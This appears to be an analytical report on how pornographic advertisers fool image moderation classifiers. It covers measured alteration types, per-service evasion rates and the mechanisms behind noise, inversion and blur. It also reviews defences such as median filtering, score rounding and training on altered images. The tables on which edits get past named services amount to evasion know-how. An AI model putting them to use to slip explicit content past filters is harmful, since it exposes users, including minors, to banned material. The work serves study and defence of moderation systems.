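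The choice of harmless training pictures strongly affected the network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random explicit picture above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). With only celebrity photographs as harmless examples, the AUC was 0.64. Adding pictures of women in everyday clothes raised it to 0.72, and adding pictures of athletes and of single body parts or garments raised it to 0.94. Athletes show a lot of bare skin, and without such pictures the network had few examples from which to learn the difference between bare skin and pornography.

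In the last step, the team submits each flagged image to four existing detectors: Google's Cloud Vision, Baidu's image moderation API, Clarifai's NSFW classifier and Yahoo's open_nsfw. An image counts as a find only if at least one of the four misses it.

### How reliable the count is

Yuan and colleagues tested Malèna on 500 images that they had labelled by hand, half of them adverts of the kind they were looking for. Malèna flagged 233 images, 212 of them correctly, for a precision of 91%. Its recall was 85%, because it missed 38 of the 250 adverts. In 26 of those cases, it failed to detect the text. The 21 false alarms were mostly comics, athletes and other pictures of women.

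The 91% figure does not apply to the full collection, where adverts were far rarer than in the test. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other test images, or 8.4%. At that rate it would have flagged about 340,000 harmless images on the two platforms, but it reported only 4,353 images in all. Ordinary uploads must therefore have been much easier to classify than the test images, and the test doesn't establish how many of the 4,353 are genuine. Even one false alarm per 10,000 images would account for about 400 of them. The team later looked through all the finds for another purpose and calls them confirmed. It could have removed mistakes then, but it does not report how many it removed.

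### What the advertisers did

The team sorted the alterations into seven types.

| Alteration | Adverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Colour change | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick pattern | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlaid pictures | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers often combined alterations. In 816 adverts they used at least three types. (That is 18.7% of the total, although the team prints 19.8%.)

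By these counts, at least 88 of the adverts had none of the seven alterations. The alterations in the table total 5,897, and the 816 adverts with three or more account for at least 2,448 of them, which leaves at most 3,449 for the other 3,537 adverts. Malèna doesn't check whether an image has been altered, so an ordinary pornographic advert that Clarifai's classifier missed would also count as a find.

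The figures also reflect the habits of a few groups. By linking adverts that shared a picture or a contact, Yuan and colleagues traced 1,325 of them to one campaign on Tieba, which promoted at least seven sex apps. In that campaign, 1,238 adverts were versions of the same picture, altered with noise, blur, covering, transparency or greyscale. That picture accounts for 28% of all the finds, and the three largest campaigns account for 56%. The order of the table could have been different if the largest campaign had preferred rotation to noise.

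That campaign is also the best evidence that the alterations were deliberate, because more than a thousand different versions of one picture are hard to explain as accidents. A single noisy or blurred picture might just be a poor copy.

The table shows how often advertisers used each alteration, not how well it worked. Noise may be common because it gets past filters, because it is easy to add to thousands of files, or because it spoils the picture less than other edits. To compare effectiveness, the team had to run a separate test on ordinary pornographic pictures that it distorted itself.

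Some advertisers put stickers over the breasts. Under a policy like Hive's, a low detector score would have been correct for some of these pictures.

Advertisers also disguised their contact details. They used handwriting and hollow or half-transparent letters, and replaced the names of chat apps with emojis or similar-sounding words. A standard open-source reader failed on 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the adverts, but WeChat could still read them. Similar tricks appear outside pornography and outside China. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 toxic items from Twitter, Instagram, Weibo and Tieba and derived 21 kinds of alteration from them. Their work covers harmful text that users place inside images, so it gives no figures for nudity.

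### What the four detectors caught

The table shows how many of the 4,353 adverts each existing detector recognised.

| Detector | Adverts detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| open_nsfw (Yahoo) | 1,728 | 39.7% |
| Baidu | 1,546 | 35.5% |
| Google | 1,310 | 30.1% |
| Clarifai | 1,242 | 28.5% |

Yuan and colleagues print 30.9% for Google, but 1,310 of 4,353 is 30.1%. All four detectors missed 35.6% of the adverts.

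These rates are far below the detectors' general accuracy because the team left out every advert that all four recognised. Suppose advertisers post 1,000 altered pictures and all four detectors catch 900. The study would count only the other 100, so a detector that caught 30 of those would have a detection rate of 30% in the table, despite catching 930 of the 1,000. Every advert in the study got past at least one detector, so the four rates could not average more than 75%. In the 2019 comparison by Li and colleagues, Baidu's and Google's services each flagged at least 90% of unaltered pornographic pictures.

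The platforms had probably also removed some adverts before the team could collect them. If their filters caught the easiest ones, the remaining adverts were harder to detect than average. The study also left out pictures too heavily altered for Malèna to detect, which had the opposite effect.

The figures for Baidu suggest that a fooled classifier was not the only problem. Baidu's moderation API recognised 1,546 of the adverts, but only 958 of all the finds came from Weibo. At least 588 adverts that Baidu's commercial service could recognise were therefore on Tieba, Baidu's own platform. Baidu may not have run that service on Tieba posts, or may have used a stricter threshold for removal there. Some of the adverts may also have been waiting for removal, because the team's program kept revisiting the newest posts in order to save images before moderators deleted them. (By the end of August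 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted most of the Tieba accounts involved.)

### No sign of near-invisible changes

The team also looked for the near-invisible computed changes studied in most laboratory research. It searched all the images it had found for any that looked clear but had evaded all four detectors. It found none, even when it included images without advertising.

The result is probably not due to Malèna failing to detect pictures with near-invisible changes. Yuan and colleagues made 200 such pictures with a strong gradient attack on Yahoo's open_nsfw. That model classified all 200 as harmless, but Malèna caught 196.

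The check does not rule out every computed attack. The team built its 200 examples to fool Yahoo's model, and changes computed for one model often have little effect on another, as Shi and colleagues later found with vision-language models. Malèna may have caught the examples for that reason. The search also counted only pictures that evaded all four detectors. If an advertiser had computed a faint change against Baidu's service alone, the other three would probably have recognised the picture, and the search would have excluded it.

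Advertisers had little need for such methods, because their customers would put up with visible changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives a lighter example of simple attacks, in which Twitter users competed to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They succeeded with granola bars, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, apparently without any expertise in machine learning.

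### How far the 2018 results apply elsewhere

China bans online pornography and its platforms regularly remove it, so advertisers there have an unusually strong reason to disguise their pictures. In a smaller search of 80,000 images from popular tweets, Yuan and colleagues found only six disguised adverts, or about one in 13,000. That is about a fourteenth of the rate on the Chinese platforms, though six cases give only a rough estimate. The Twitter rules they cite banned adult content only from profile and header pictures, so advertisers there had less reason to disguise it.

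On Weibo, one in 239 of the collected images was altered, compared with one in 1,123 on Tieba. These rates are not typical of either platform as a whole. The team collected images from the 63 busiest Tieba forums and from comments under posts by Weibo accounts with more than 10,000 followers, because spammers prefer places with large audiences.

The detectors have also changed since 2018, and nobody appears to have repeated the search for altered pornography on a live platform at a similar scale.

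### Filters that missed images and filters that did not act

Recent reports describe plenty of pornography on platforms that ban it, but they contain much less evidence of altered images. One of the few possible cases comes from TikTok, where the campaign group Global Witness set up four accounts posing as 13-year-olds. The app's search suggestions led them to pornography, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. The radio station WJBC reported that, according to Global Witness, some of the clips seemed to have been spliced into innocuous videos to get past moderation. Splicing leaves the explicit frames unaltered but surrounds them with harmless ones. Global Witness inferred the purpose from the result, and the same clips might have got through without splicing.

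The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, which makes it easier to see why a filter fails. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the labels Bluesky gave to 10.6 million posts in 2025. About 7.4 million were for pornography, and Bluesky usually applied those within seconds, which means a machine chose them.

The researchers checked 111 posts that carried the "porn" label and judged all of them unsafe. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, however, Bluesky's filter had labelled only six of the 10 that they judged to belong in one of its automatically labelled categories (sexual content, gore and self-harm). Counting every kind of harm, it had labelled six of 27 unsafe posts, or 22%, compared with the 12% in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*.

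Singh and colleagues rebuilt the filter to find out why it missed posts. Bluesky sends each picture to Hive, which returns a score for each of about a hundred visual classes. Fixed rules then turn some of those scores into labels. The researchers took 336 labelled pictures and searched 40 million posts for the unlabelled picture most similar to each. Their copy of the filter flagged 47 of the 336 unlabelled pictures. The researchers inspected the other 289 by hand and judged 36 unsafe.

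Hive's classifier had picked up something relevant in all 36 pictures. For 22 of them, it gave a fairly high score, but still below the threshold, on a class that Bluesky's rules use. For the other 14, it gave high scores only on classes that the rules don't use. The pictures therefore got past the rules without anyone having to fool the classifier. The team did not measure how many harmless pictures a lower threshold would flag.

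The rebuilt filter reproduced 311 of Bluesky's 336 original labels. It uses rules that Bluesky published in April 2024 and may have changed since. The 36 missed pictures include gore and self-harm as well as nudity, so that count does not measure missed nudity alone.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, appears not to have applied its filter equally to all uploads. AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) identified more than 3,000 pornographic adverts that Meta had approved over the previous year, with over 8 million views in the European Union. The organisation, which investigates the algorithms of large platforms, also found that Meta removed such pictures when ordinary accounts posted them but approved identical ones as paid adverts.

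The content was the same, so an alteration can't explain the different outcomes. Meta had a system that recognised the pictures, but either did not use it on adverts or did not act on its results. AI Forensics concludes that Meta exempts paying advertisers from the rules. The comparison is consistent with that, but also with a separate review system for adverts that has a weaker classifier or a higher threshold.

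Later reports on Meta's adverts also describe mostly undisguised material. In *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta*, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes adverts in which AI-generated women openly bare their breasts or perform sex acts. (Nudifiers are apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.) Indicator's *Meta ran thousands of pornbait ads for fraudulent networks* describes 3,506 adverts that promised pornography but sent people to unrelated websites. Most showed women in scanty clothing, which a nudity classifier could correctly pass. A few showed short pornographic clips with text laid over them. The text may have confused a classifier, but it was also the sales message, and Indicator did not test the clips without it.

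Indicator's 2026 audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that at least 5,909 of these adverts promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Checking adverts against a list of those names would have caught about half of them without an image classifier.

A filter can also fail because too much material arrives at once. On 22 December 2025, about 17,000 automated accounts broadcast pornographic and violent videos on the Chinese video app Kuaishou for 90 minutes (Li, 2025, *AI-powered cyberattack on Kuaishou exposes need to bolster defenses*). Kuaishou said the attack had overwhelmed its moderation, and it shut down all livestreaming to stop the broadcasts. One outside expert thought the attackers had designed the recordings to evade detection, but the company mentioned only prerecorded explicit videos. In February 2026,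 Beijing's internet regulator fined Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan (about $17 million) for failing to fix security weaknesses promptly and to act at once against the illegal content (Cao, 2026, *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities*).

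## Why simple edits change the classifier's answer

There are several possible reasons why the edits that advertisers used on Tieba and Weibo can stop a classifier from flagging a picture that a customer can still recognise. An edit might remove the skin colour that the classifier relies on, or damage the edges and textures it needs. It might also produce a kind of picture that was missing from the training data. Some pictures may have scored only just above the threshold before the edit, and resizing may remove the detail that an edit has left. These causes can act together, and counting the edits doesn't show which ones are responsible. Experiments can partly separate them because they predict different results.

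### A controlled comparison of five distortions

Yuan and colleagues compared the effects of noise, blur, rotation, colour changes and transparency on the same 250 pornographic images. They applied each distortion at four settings, then scored all 5,250 images, including the originals, with Yahoo's open_nsfw and Google's Cloud Vision.

Even the weakest noise lowered the scores considerably, and stronger noise lowered them only slightly more. Blur and transparency lowered the scores much more at higher settings. They affected Google's service less than open_nsfw, but noise affected it more.

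Rotating pictures diagonally made them much harder to detect, but rotating them by 90 or 180 degrees did not. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training sets lacked pictures at diagonal angles. This is plausible because people in photographs lie down as well as stand, so a picture rotated by 90 degrees often still looks ordinary.

A diagonal turn also requires new pixel values, which a quarter turn does not, and the picture no longer fits its frame. If a square picture turns by 45 degrees inside a frame of the same size, it loses about 17% of its area at the corners, and blank triangles fill the gaps. If the frame grows to hold the whole picture, the picture fills only half of it. The team does not say which method it used, but either could lower the score even if the training data had included tilted bodies.

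For the colour test, Yuan and colleagues made grey, blue, green and red versions of each picture. Both detectors recognised the red versions most easily and had the most trouble with the green ones. The team concludes that both detectors probably use skin colour, since red was the closest to it. They report scores rather than the share of pictures that passed a threshold, so a lower score did not necessarily mean a changed decision. They also do not explain how they converted Google's verbal ratings into numbers.

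### Looking for what a classifier uses

The first nudity detectors were designed to look for skin colour. Riccio and colleagues describe programs that calculated what share of a picture's pixels were skin-coloured. These programs were sensitive to lighting, worked poorly across different skin tones and misclassified people in bikinis. A 1990s program called "Finding Naked People" added a search within the skin-coloured areas for long shapes that might be limbs. It detected 52% of 138 pictures of naked people. Converting a picture to greyscale should defeat any program of this kind, because none of the pixels would count as skin.

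A neural network learns its own features from examples, so researchers have to work out afterwards which ones it uses. In Clarifai's *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity* (2016), Compton did this for an early version of the company's NSFW model. Compton scored many small crops of one photograph and found that those filled with skin tended to count as unsafe. The next test covered one area of the photograph at a time and scored what remained. The "safe" score rises when the cover hides something the model had classified as explicit, so the resulting occlusion map shows how much each area contributes.

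An occlusion map gives evidence of cause because it is made by covering parts of an image and measuring how the output changes. But it applies to only one model and one picture, and the cover is itself unusual in a photograph. The map also can't show which property of the covered area affected the output. An area of skin has the colour of skin, but also smooth shading and few straight edges. Compton warned that such maps are often too blurry to explain what a network is doing.

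Compton traced strong responses inside the network back to the pixels that caused them and found that the model treated red lips and navels as signs of unsafe content, probably because too few of the safe training pictures contained them. Clarifai's test set of 428,271 pictures had the same gap, so it would not have exposed the problem.

In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* (2016), Goh used a generator trained on unrelated natural images to turn a list of numbers into a picture, then adjusted the numbers step by step to raise or lower the classifier's NSFW score. The highest-scoring pictures were clearly pornographic, and the lowest-scoring ones showed pastoral scenery, which activates the model's "safe" neuron. Goh thought the scenery probably reflected the safe pictures in the training set.

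Goh then combined open_nsfw with a network that recognises places to make explicit and harmless versions of eight kinds of scene. Three of the five harmless desert pictures scored 0.5 or more, while no harmless picture of the other seven kinds scored above 0.4. Sand can look like skin and dunes can look like bodies, so open_nsfw may rely on colour, shape or both.

Synthesised pictures can show that a pattern is enough to produce a high or low score, but not how much the classifier relies on that pattern in real photographs. The generator also limits which pictures can appear, and Goh published favourites rather than a random sample.

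Errors on real photographs also vary with skin tone. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers and found more mistakes on pictures of people with lighter skin. The classifiers also wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. Reliance on colour could contribute to the skin-tone difference, as could training on pornographic pictures that mostly show light-skinned people.

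### Why skin colour is not enough

Current services probably don't rely mainly on skin colour. In the 2026 comparison by Alecci and colleagues, neither greyscale nor channel swapping got more than 4.2% of flagged pornography past any of the three services. Both edits should defeat a classifier that relies mainly on skin colour. Channel swapping is arguably the harder test, because it gives skin a wrong colour instead of none.

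Google's service may have become less dependent on colour since Yuan and colleagues tested it in 2018, but the two tests are hard to compare. A green version of an image can discard most of the information in the red and blue channels, whereas channel swapping keeps all of it. A score can also fall a long way without crossing the threshold.

Colour inversion got 44% of flagged pictures past Amazon's service. Inversion changes hues, as channel swapping does, but it also makes light areas dark and dark areas light. The reversed brightness is the more likely cause, since Amazon's service performed well on pictures with missing or wrong colours.

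Earlier experiments confirm that reversing brightness alone can make a network misclassify images. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained small networks to recognise German traffic signs. A network trained on greyscale signs recognised 98.1% of ordinary greyscale signs but only 12.3% of their negatives. These images contained no colour, so a change of colour cannot explain the drop. For a network trained on colour signs, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 12.7%. Ten people also sorted the same kinds of pictures, and their accuracy was less than two percentage points lower on the negatives.

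### Edits missing from the training data

The traffic-sign networks were not trained on any negative images. On a more varied collection of animals and vehicles, the accuracy of Hosseini and colleagues' best network fell less, from 84.0% to 47.9%. They attribute the smaller drop to the training pictures, which showed the same kind of object in many colours.

*Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) tested this explanation more directly. The researchers trained a network on ordinary pictures of ten classes and negatives of nine of them, and it then recognised negatives of the tenth class too. The network was therefore capable of handling negatives, but training on ordinary pictures alone had not taught it to.

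A classifier that is robust to one edit can still fail on another that seems no worse. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on a particular distortion outperformed people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, even though the two kinds of noise look much the same to a person.

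Newer models were trained on far more varied pictures. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common distortions, presumably because their huge training sets contain examples of them. Negatives are rarer than dark or grainy photographs, and they still cause errors. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open vision-language models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Greyscale and channel swapping each reduced accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Inversion, which also did the most damage at Amazon, reduced it by an average of 10.1.

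The comparison is inexact because some questions may be about colour, and inverting a picture can change the correct answer to those. On MMMU-Pro, a harder question set that depends more on reasoning, inversion lowered scores by only 1.4 points. That is weak evidence of robustness, because the models could answer many of those questions without the pictures. Removing the pictures lowered scores by 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro and 46.7 on MMBench.

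### Edges, texture and shape

Most image networks begin by detecting edges. The first layer of open_nsfw has 64 small filters that move across the picture, each responding to a simple pattern, such as a boundary at a particular angle. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Yuan and colleagues printed these maps for an original picture and for examples of their seven types of alteration. Blur weakens edges, while noise and added textures introduce false ones. They conclude that the alterations seriously degrade the features that later layers depend on.

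The comparison shows that the edits affect the network's first layer, but not that the changes there cause the wrong answer. Any visible edit changes these maps, including edits that don't change the classifier's answer. The team shows pictures of the maps but no measurements, and does not compare altered images that passed with those the model still flagged. A stronger test would substitute the original image's maps while the network processes the altered image, and check whether the correct answer returns.

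In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured which features matter for classifying everyday objects. They removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs. They used greyscale to remove colour and a smoothing filter to reduce texture. They also cut each picture into 36 tiles and shuffled them to disrupt local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

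| Viewer | Colour removed | Texture reduced | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 97.9 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4 | 79.5 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8 | 86.7 | 61.8 |
| CLIP | 98.4 | 94.9 | 75.8 |

Open_nsfw is a slimmer version of ResNet-50, so it may also depend on local shape. That would help explain why blur works, because blur damages shape as well as texture. In a separate check, Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur preserved about 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape by their measures.

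This low reliance on colour may not hold for nudity classifiers, however. When the team trained ResNet-50 on medical pictures, removing colour reduced accuracy substantially on most datasets. Judging nudity also involves looking at skin, so a nudity classifier could rely on colour more than one that recognises dogs and chairs. The greyscale results for the commercial services are more direct evidence.

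Small distortions of shape can hurt a model's performance more than obvious changes in brightness. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, severe darkening lowered the models' MMBench scores by 1.6 points, while a mild "glass blur", which displaces pixels over short distances, lowered them by 8.1. The researchers suggest that such distortions disrupt the small square patches into which these models divide a picture, but they did not test that explanation.

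Distortion also affects CLIP's embeddings. *Mint* (2025) applied 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths and found that stronger distortion made the embeddings of different classes harder to tell apart. The spread between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. *Uniformity First* (2025) found that mentioning the distortion in CLIP's text prompt did not restore its accuracy, which suggests that the embedding had lost the information. LAION's NSFW detector takes only the embedding as input, so it could not recover what was lost. Both studies used pictures of everyday objects, and neither measured how often distortion causes explicit pictures to be classified as safe.

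### Why visible noise works

Random noise barely affected the open classifiers in UnsafeBench, but salt-and-pepper noise got 30% to 46% of flagged pictures past the commercial services. Much of the difference is because the salt-and-pepper noise was stronger. Tiny random changes mostly cancel out, as in the linear example, so random noise has to be far stronger than a gradient attack to change the score by the same amount.

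Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out the relationship. They treated each picture as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and measured the straight-line distance between points. If σ is the typical size of the noise on each value and n is the number of values, a noisy copy lies at a distance of about σ√n from the original. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat, and a share μ of the noisy copies falls on the wrong side. The nearest misclassified picture is then at a distance of

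d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, which is −2.33 for 1%. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and a σ of 0.1, the noisy copies lie about 5.5 from the original. If 1% of them are misclassified, there is a misclassified picture only 0.23 away, which is 24 times closer. A gradient attack searches for that nearby picture, whereas random noise goes in all directions and rarely crosses the boundary. The gap is wider for larger pictures, because σ√n grows with the number of pixels and d does not.

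Real networks followed this formula closely, although their boundaries are not exactly flat. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph at a distance of about 31 from the original, while a gradient attack succeeded at a distance of 0.19.

Strong noise seems to push the classifier's answer in one direction, which a flat boundary can't explain. If the boundary were flat, noise would be as likely to raise a flagged picture's score as to lower it, so at most half of the noisy copies could pass. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, however, the scores dropped at the first noise level and stayed low.

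Noise may change the classifier's answer because many of these networks set negative filter responses to zero before passing them to the next layer. Noise that averages zero in the pixels then has a positive average inside the network. If a filter's responses to pure noise follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation s, their average after this step is about 0.4s. Strong noise therefore produces false responses all over the picture, which can mask the responses to the outline of a body.

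The answer then depends on which label the classifier defaults to when it finds no clear evidence. One network that Geirhos and colleagues tested labelled nearly every very noisy picture "bottle". Open_nsfw probably defaults to "safe", since it gave low NSFW scores to the generator's random pictures, which looked like abstract art. If a classifier defaulted to "unsafe", the same noise would make it flag harmless pictures instead of missing pornography.

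Saxena and colleagues report that open vision-language models tolerate noise better than distortions of shape, but that sensitivity to noise varies by model. The strongest level of one kind of noise lowered scores by 12.9 points for Google's Gemma model and 5.1 for the Qwen models. OpenAI's moderation service, which also runs on a general-purpose model, was vulnerable to noise in the 2026 test. Strong results on questions about everyday pictures therefore don't guarantee stable moderation decisions.

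### Starting score and image size

In experiments by Ford and colleagues, pictures that started closer to the decision boundary tended to be misclassified at weaker noise levels. On OpenAI's service, the edit strength needed to change the decision varied widely between pictures. Differences in starting scores would produce this variation, but the scores weren't published, so nobody can check whether the decision changed first for the lowest-scoring pictures.

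The starting score can't explain why one edit works better than another on the same pictures. Inversion succeeded far more often than greyscale against Amazon's service, although each picture started with the same score in both tests. Borderline scores also can't explain the 2019 results. Most of the flagged pictures had high scores, but Li and colleagues still got all of them past every service by adding enough noise.

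Resizing alone doesn't explain why an edit changes the classifier's answer, because a service resizes both the original and the edited copy. It matters when an edit makes the explicit content small, as an image grid does. Resizing should help the classifier against fine noise. If it averages each block of 10 by 10 pixels, noise that is independent from pixel to pixel falls to a tenth of its strength. Some resizing methods use only a few neighbouring pixels and give less protection.

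A light blur on a large photograph may make little difference, since resizing would have removed the same fine detail anyway. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers the hypothesis that models with a fixed input size may lose more detail to blur than models that examine a picture at several scales. Resampling can also cause errors. The harshest resampling in the tests by Saxena and colleagues reduced accuracy by up to 34 points.

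### What remains inference for closed services

The evidence about filters, embeddings and distances to the boundary comes from open models and mostly concerns everyday objects. With commercial services, researchers can only compare answers before and after an edit. Such comparisons in the 2026 test showed that skin colour was not the main basis for the decisions, because most of the pictures remained flagged without it.

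The available evidence does not establish why inversion worked so well against Amazon's classifier. The model may never have been trained on negatives, but Amazon has not published its training data. The service could also look for people first and check only the areas where it finds them, as Malèna does. If it failed to find the people in a negative, an outside tester would see the same result. Google's and OpenAI's better results on inversion could come from more varied training data, a different design or both.

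Researchers could test the effects of hue and brightness separately by changing one while preserving the other, whereas inversion changes both. Such a test would show which property affects a closed service's answer, but not which part of the service fails.

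## How vendors and platforms respond

Vendors can examine how an altered picture gets past their service, but publish very little about it. Their documentation covers new models, thresholds and human review, and customers decide how many missed pictures they can accept. Researchers have proposed more specific defences, but have tested few of them on commercial services.

### What the vendors say

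Li and colleagues reported their 2019 findings to the companies they had tested and describe the responses as active and positive, but they do not mention any fix. AWS and Google have since replaced their models. AWS announced better accuracy and new labels in February 2024. Google announced a new SafeSearch model to improve quality in its Cloud *Vision release notes* on 19 December 2024. These aims are too general to count as a documented fix for altered pictures.

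Google planned to support both models for 90 days and then make the new one the default. If it kept to that schedule, the new model became the default on 19 March 2025, and the 2026 test by Alecci and colleagues measured that model or a later one.

A vendor's model update can change which edited pictures pass, even if the platform using the model changes nothing. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores as it upgrades its model. When AWS moved video customers to a new moderation model in 2024, it told them to review the labels and scores and adjust their rules if necessary. AWS also returns the model version with each result, so customers can tell when the model has changed.

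AWS advises customers in its *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* to measure accuracy on their own pictures. Alecci and colleagues also recommend regular tests with realistic edits. A platform could do both by keeping a fixed set of labelled pictures and altered copies, and retesting the classifier on them after every update.

Neither OpenAI's developer guide nor its June 2026 information sheet mentions altered images. The sheet lists de-identified real-world data, expert labels and targeted synthetic data among the training sources. Any of these could include altered images, but OpenAI has not said whether they do.

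AWS doesn't discuss deliberate alterations in its answers about moderation, but it does state that its moderation service is not an exhaustive filter. It also warns that the service may miss more inappropriate content in pictures smaller than 320 by 240 pixels. Li and colleagues used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so their results may understate how well the service handled larger uploads.

As a rule of thumb, AWS recommends that the smallest object in a picture span at least 5% of the shorter side. Objects in an image grid can easily be smaller than that. For example, a body part that shrinks to 10 pixels in a 4 by 4 grid spans only 4.5% of a 224-pixel side.

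Microsoft's current service, Azure AI Content Safety, rates text and images in the same four categories of harm, according to Microsoft's *Harm categories*. The *Transparency Note* advises customers to experiment with severity levels and to explain to users how they moderate content. Alecci and colleagues did not test Microsoft's service, so their results don't show whether it has improved since 2019, when it was the easiest of the five to fool.

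All four vendors return graded results, so customers can set their own thresholds. A lower threshold may still catch an edited picture. For example, if an edit lowers AWS's confidence in a nudity label from 95% to 40%, AWS omits the label at the default minimum of 50% but returns it to a customer who has set the minimum to 30%. That customer will also receive more false alarms. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic decisions to block.

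### Filtering out noise

Hosseini and colleagues had suggested that services remove noise from a picture before classifying it. Li and colleagues tried this with two common filters. They could not change the services, so they filtered the altered pictures on their own computers before submitting them.

A median filter sorts the values in a small square around each pixel and replaces the pixel with the middle value. In a 3 by 3 square, a lone white dot among eight ordinary pixels is at the end of the sorted list, so the filter removes it. An extreme value survives only if at least five of the nine pixels have it. If noise turns 5% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 picture black or white at random, the filter leaves fewer than one such pixel per picture on average.

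The best filter depends on the type of noise. A Gaussian filter takes a weighted average, which spreads each dot of noise over neighbouring pixels but works well on Gaussian noise. A plain average of nine values reduces Gaussian noise to 33% of its strength, while the median reduces it to about 41%.

The table gives the attack success rates for pornographic pictures, in per cent.

| Edit | Filter | AWS | Alibaba | Azure | Baidu | Google |
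|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Gaussian | 98 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Median | 8 | 7 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | None | 46 | 3 | 56 | 2 | 54 |
| | Gaussian | 22 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 38 |
| | Median | 37 | 42 | 40 | 4 | 43 |
| Greyscale | None | 11 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 4 |
| | Gaussian | 11 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| | Median | 7 | 22 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
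| Pure black and white | None | 98 | 88 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| | Gaussian | 79 | 48 | 16 | 22 | 100 |
| | Median | 98 | 88 | 88 | 100 | 100 |

The median filter stopped most salt-and-pepper attacks on AWS and Alibaba but none on Azure or Google. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. The 100% attack success rates understate the benefit of filtering, because the team increased the noise until each attack worked. With the Gaussian filter, successful attacks on Azure, Baidu and Google needed almost twice as much noise as without it, and the extra noise made the pictures less attractive to viewers.

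On Alibaba, the median filter raised the success rate of Gaussian noise attacks from 3% to 42%. Both filters also raised the success rate of greyscale attacks from 0% to 22%, or about 15 of 67 pictures. Greyscale pictures have no added noise to remove, which suggests that the filtering itself removed detail the classifier needed. The team notes that both filters also reduce accuracy to some extent, but gives no figures for unaltered pictures.

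The Gaussian filter did best on pure black-and-white pictures, at least on Azure and Baidu. It probably blended the black and white dots back into shades of grey. The median filter had no effect on these pictures.

The team also tested the filters on its other attacks. The median filter cut the success rate of scattered pixel changes on pornography to less than 5%, and it stopped the local search, which relies on small changes. It cut the success rate of the boundary search by only about 10%, because that search starts with a large change. The Gaussian filter had little effect on any of the three attacks.

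A vendor could choose a filter for each picture, but it would first have to identify the alteration. Many of the advertisers on Tieba and Weibo combined several alterations, and neither filter can restore inverted colours or straighten a rotated picture.

### Limiting what an attacker can learn

Vendors can try to obstruct query-guided searches by limiting queries. In the 2019 test, every successful search took fewer than 3,000 queries, and more than half took no more than 1,000. A website that checks 100,000 uploads a day legitimately sends far more than that. Li and colleagues therefore concluded that a limit high enough for ordinary customers would not stop the searches.

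To detect an attacker's search, a vendor could look for long runs of nearly identical pictures from one customer rather than a high total number of pictures. This could also raise false alarms when thousands of people upload copies of the same meme.

Services can also make an attacker's search harder by returning less precise scores. Suppose a small change to a picture lowers its score from 0.934 to 0.931. An attacker who sees both numbers keeps the change and looks for another. If the service rounds to one decimal place, both scores appear as 0.9, and the attacker can't tell that the change helped.

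Li and colleagues suspected that some vendors had already adopted this defence, since AWS and Alibaba returned rough scores and Google returned only words. The boundary search still worked on most of the pictures Google had flagged, because it needs only the classifier's decision. Returning only a label would block searches that depend on scores, but customers could no longer set their own thresholds or tell a borderline result from a clear one. OpenAI instead introduced omni-moderation with scores calibrated to reflect likelihood, which it said would give developers finer control.

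Neither defence affects edits made without feedback, such as inverting a picture's colours, which requires no score and only one submission. An advertiser can also make up for the lack of feedback by posting many versions of a picture. The largest campaign on Tieba posted more than 1,200 versions of one picture.

### Training on altered pictures

Li and colleagues suggest that vendors add greyscale pictures, black-and-white pictures and the results of guided searches to their training data. Greyscale copies are easy to make, but each guided search takes hundreds of queries. The extra pictures also make training take longer. For example, adding one copy of every picture for each of seven edits makes the training set eight times as large.

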